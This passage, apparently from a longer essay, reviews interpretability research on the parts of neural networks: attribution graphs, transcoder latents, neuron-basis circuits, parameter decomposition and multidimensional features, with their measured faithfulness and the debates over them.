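Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form. When Claude is asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answers "B" because a latent marks B as the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between latents.

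A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check its predictions in the original network. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one latent on another with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. They found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

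According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, five organizations, including Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts both text and images, and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators and reports median rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 between the graphs' predictions and the effects of ablation. The method therefore works in different kinds of networks, but its predictions are still only roughly accurate.

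### One-way graphs and feedback

These attribution graphs are examples of complex localization, like Wernicke's account of language. Wernicke assumed that processing runs in one direction, and he could have been wrong. An attribution graph runs in one direction by design, because activity in a single pass through a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A graph of that pass therefore can't contain a loop.

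Feedback becomes possible when the model generates more than one token. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so a latent near the output can influence latents in the first layers one step later. An attribution graph explains one token and treats the previous text as given. If a latent's activity depends on text it helped to produce, the model is an integrated system in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, and researchers would have to link the graphs for successive tokens to explain it.

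Something similar can happen within one pass. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues saw latents for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark. Latents for the city and the country then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The effect is much like feedback between two parts, although the graph has no loop. The cross-layer transcoder represents the Copenhagen latents only once, in the first layer, which makes the graph simpler but hides the exchange.

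### Which latents affect which

To judge whether a network is nearly decomposable into latents, researchers need to know how strongly the latents affect one another in general. Transcoders let them estimate this without choosing a prompt. The weight between two latents is the dot product of what the first writes to the residual stream and what the second reads from it. Because all the latents share the residual stream, nearly every pair has a nonzero weight, which can be large even if the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent for naming games, and many of these connections made no obvious sense.

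They therefore adjusted each weight *V*ₛₜ for how strongly the source is active when the target is:

adjusted weight = *V*ₛₜ × E[*a*ₛ*a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ]

where E is an average over many texts. Suppose one source has a weight of 3 but is never active with the target, while another has a weight of 0.2 and always has a strength of 5 when the target is active. Their adjusted weights are 0 and 1. After this adjustment, many more of the connections made sense.

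The effects between latents may therefore be sparse on ordinary text even though the weights are not. But the adjustment strongly affects which connections count as strong, since some tiny weights end up among the strongest. It also misses inhibition. For example, Claude has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. If one latent always kept another inactive, the two would never be active together, so their adjusted weight would be zero however strong the effect was. Researchers who miss this kind of inhibition could easily overestimate how separate the parts are.

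The connections between latents are easier to understand over a narrow range of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues mapped the weights between 2,931 latents for two-digit addition in the 18-layer model and could make sense of most of the connections. Across all kinds of text, they found the connections mostly hard to understand. On a single prompt, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A one-way graph with 300 nodes can have at most 44,850 connections, so one with 20,000 is hardly sparse, since it has almost half of the possible connections.

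It is also unclear how to group the latents. On the acronym prompt, three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers treated them as one part because only the initial D mattered. They tried to find such groups automatically, for example by clustering the matrix of connections, but no method worked well enough for all the groups they needed. If the matrix had consisted of clear blocks that matched the latents' roles, clustering should have worked.

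*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) provides indirect evidence on whether combinations of latents matter. Claflin trained a second model to predict an autoencoder's reconstruction error in OpenLLaMA-3B from the active latents, and its predictions removed about 23% of the error. A weighted sum of individual latents accounted for 95.5% of this correction, and interactions between latents for 4.5%. This is encouraging, because a network in which every combination mattered would be impractical to describe. However, most of the error remained, and the experiment examined the contents of one layer, not what later layers do with them.

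### Back to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of latents. Circuits of latents should be simpler if latents are better parts than neurons, so this result is evidence against that claim. Marks and colleagues had compared latents with "neurons" that were coordinates of the sublayers' outputs, after the network has mixed the neurons' activations together. No non-linearity acts on these coordinates, so there was little reason to expect them to be good parts. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. These circuits matched those made from latents once they also used a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution, with about 200 neurons accounting for nearly all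 of the subject-verb behavior.

Starting from the thousand most important neurons, they also kept only the strongest 10% of the possible connections and still got a faithfulness above 0.8. This is some of the most direct evidence that a network's effects are sparse, but it covers only neurons and one narrow task.

Arora and colleagues then repeated an analysis that Anthropic had done with transcoders. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons that contributed strongly in Llama, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into the six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of their 50 questions, changing just one neuron in the "say a capital"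 group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

Two teams found the same subtasks in different models, using different kinds of parts. Their agreement seems to support the division into subtasks more than the choice of parts. It is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because the second team knew which groups to look for and left out more than 200 neurons, and because the subtasks follow fairly naturally from the question.

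The result undermines the claim that researchers need latents to find a circuit. It doesn't show that neurons are better parts in general, because a neuron in a circuit needs a stable role on only one task. For instance, one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. Burnston's contextualism would allow a neuron's role to vary with context in this way, but it might require a long list of contexts for each neuron.

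### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition changes the unit again, by dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treats all the weights as one long list, learns several lists that add up to it, and lets only the few most relevant ones be active on each example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that this method takes a lot of memory, because every list is as long as the original, and that it found the right mechanisms in toy models only within a very narrow range of settings. The successor that paper proposes uses much smaller pieces.

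Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each matrix of weights *W* into pieces, each with a direction *v* that it reads and a direction *u* that it writes:

*Wx* ≈ (*v*₁ · *x*)*u*₁ + (*v*₂ · *x*)*u*₂ + …

If the activation vector *x* has no component along *v*₁, the first piece contributes nothing, so removing it makes no difference on that input. A piece is therefore a step in the computation, more like an ion channel than the ions that pass through it.

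A second network learns to predict which pieces matter on each input. Training keeps the number of these pieces small and requires the output to stay about the same when researchers wholly or partly remove any combination of the others. Researchers can't test every combination, so they test random ones and search for those that change the output most. Suppose two pieces add 1 and −1 to the same total. Removing both leaves the total unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. This requirement also discourages the mistake in the animal-drawing example. If the decomposition had a separate piece for each animal, partly switching on the pieces for elephants and lions would spoil the drawing of a giraffe.

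The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, whereas larger transcoders used nearly all of their additional latents. The number of parts in use therefore depended much less on how many the researchers made available than it does for autoencoders.

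They then traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through attention in the last layer. Another responds to the verb and promotes pronouns. A graph of six pieces, at most three or four steps deep, seemed to capture both pathways and gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The higher probability was a warning sign, because the graph had left out the pathways that favour other words. When the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, a graph of 150 pieces still gave "her" a probability of 0.443.

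Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much research on circuits has the same problem, because it tests a circuit by removing everything else in only one way. Marks and colleagues set the remaining nodes to their averages, as did Arora and colleagues, so the small circuits both groups found may also leave out much of what the network does. However, the most damaging combinations may never occur in normal operation, so testing with them can exaggerate a piece's importance, as extreme steering can.

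The new parts have not yet produced a full explanation either. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their graphs show how strongly parts influence one another but not the function that relates them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. They also edited one part to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that seemed to suit their method.

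### Features with more than one dimension

A less radical change is to keep looking for parts in activation space but allow a part to have several dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues discuss research on addition by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who looked for repeating patterns in the vectors that represent numbers. They found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Keeping only the activity in these subspaces preserved much of the model's performance.

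A circle shows why such a subspace could be a single part. Place the ten possible last digits around it, 36 degrees apart, so that 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, or the digit 5. If a network represents an angle α by the two coordinates (cos α, sin α), it can add angles with the rule

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

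and a similar one for the sine. Both coordinates of each number enter into the calculation, so we can't give either coordinate a task of its own. The interactions are strong within the plane, and digits need not interact with size at all until the end. By Simon's criterion, the plane is then the natural part, and latents for "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" are only points on the circle.

Ameisen and colleagues think their latents show essentially the same method at high and low precision, but they accept that latents may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be artifacts of these repeating patterns. Claude also has important latents for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which repeating patterns, and therefore circles, don't describe well. Some parts of the computation could be planes and others single directions, and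 a method that returns only one kind will misdescribe the other.

### Revising the parts again

Researchers have proposed neurons, directions, subspaces and pieces of weight matrices as the parts of neural networks, and some have returned to neurons. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop parameter decomposition, sees this as normal scientific progress as the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described it. In his account, polysemantic neurons caused a crisis that researchers resolved by turning to directions, and problems such as feature splitting have caused another. He suggests that mechanisms, not features, are the basic units, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. He presented parameter decomposition as an early idea that might resolve the second crisis.

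One critic replied that the same argument works with "activations" in place of "parameters", since someone could equally define features by the circuits of directions they activate. If so, the definition gives no reason to prefer weights, and only results could provide one. Others questioned Sharkey's claim that parameter decomposition can't miss a mechanism because its components must add up to the original weights. That is true but of little use if one of the components is a large remainder that nobody can explain. If the mechanisms all share the same weights, the only valid component might even be the whole network. Another critic complained that the field keeps repeating failures that researchers elsewhere in machine learning had already described.

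A useful revision, unlike an excuse, leads to new predictions that turn out to be correct, as the phosphate account of fermentation did. Parameter decomposition has had such a success. Its developers argued that it should not split features, and the number of pieces in use did not grow with the number available.

The assumption that parts exist is harder to refute. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could decompose it. They acknowledge in a footnote that readers must first accept that such mechanisms exist in realistic networks. When they searched longer for damaging combinations of pieces, the decomposed model's predictions eventually bore little relation to the original's. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since such a search can exploit random noise, but they have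 no settled view of how much robustness is enough. Their argument is reasonable, but researchers can excuse any failure of the test unless they set a standard in advance.

A better test of the assumption is how much of the model's performance a few parts can reproduce, because any choice of unit could fail it. When Bushnaq and colleagues keep only the pieces that matter on each input, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. When they keep all the pieces, it does about as well as the original did after 82%. Circuits of latents also leave much of the computation in error terms. A different unit may reduce the unexplained part. If it stays large for every unit researchers try, the more likely explanation is that these networks are only partly decomposable.
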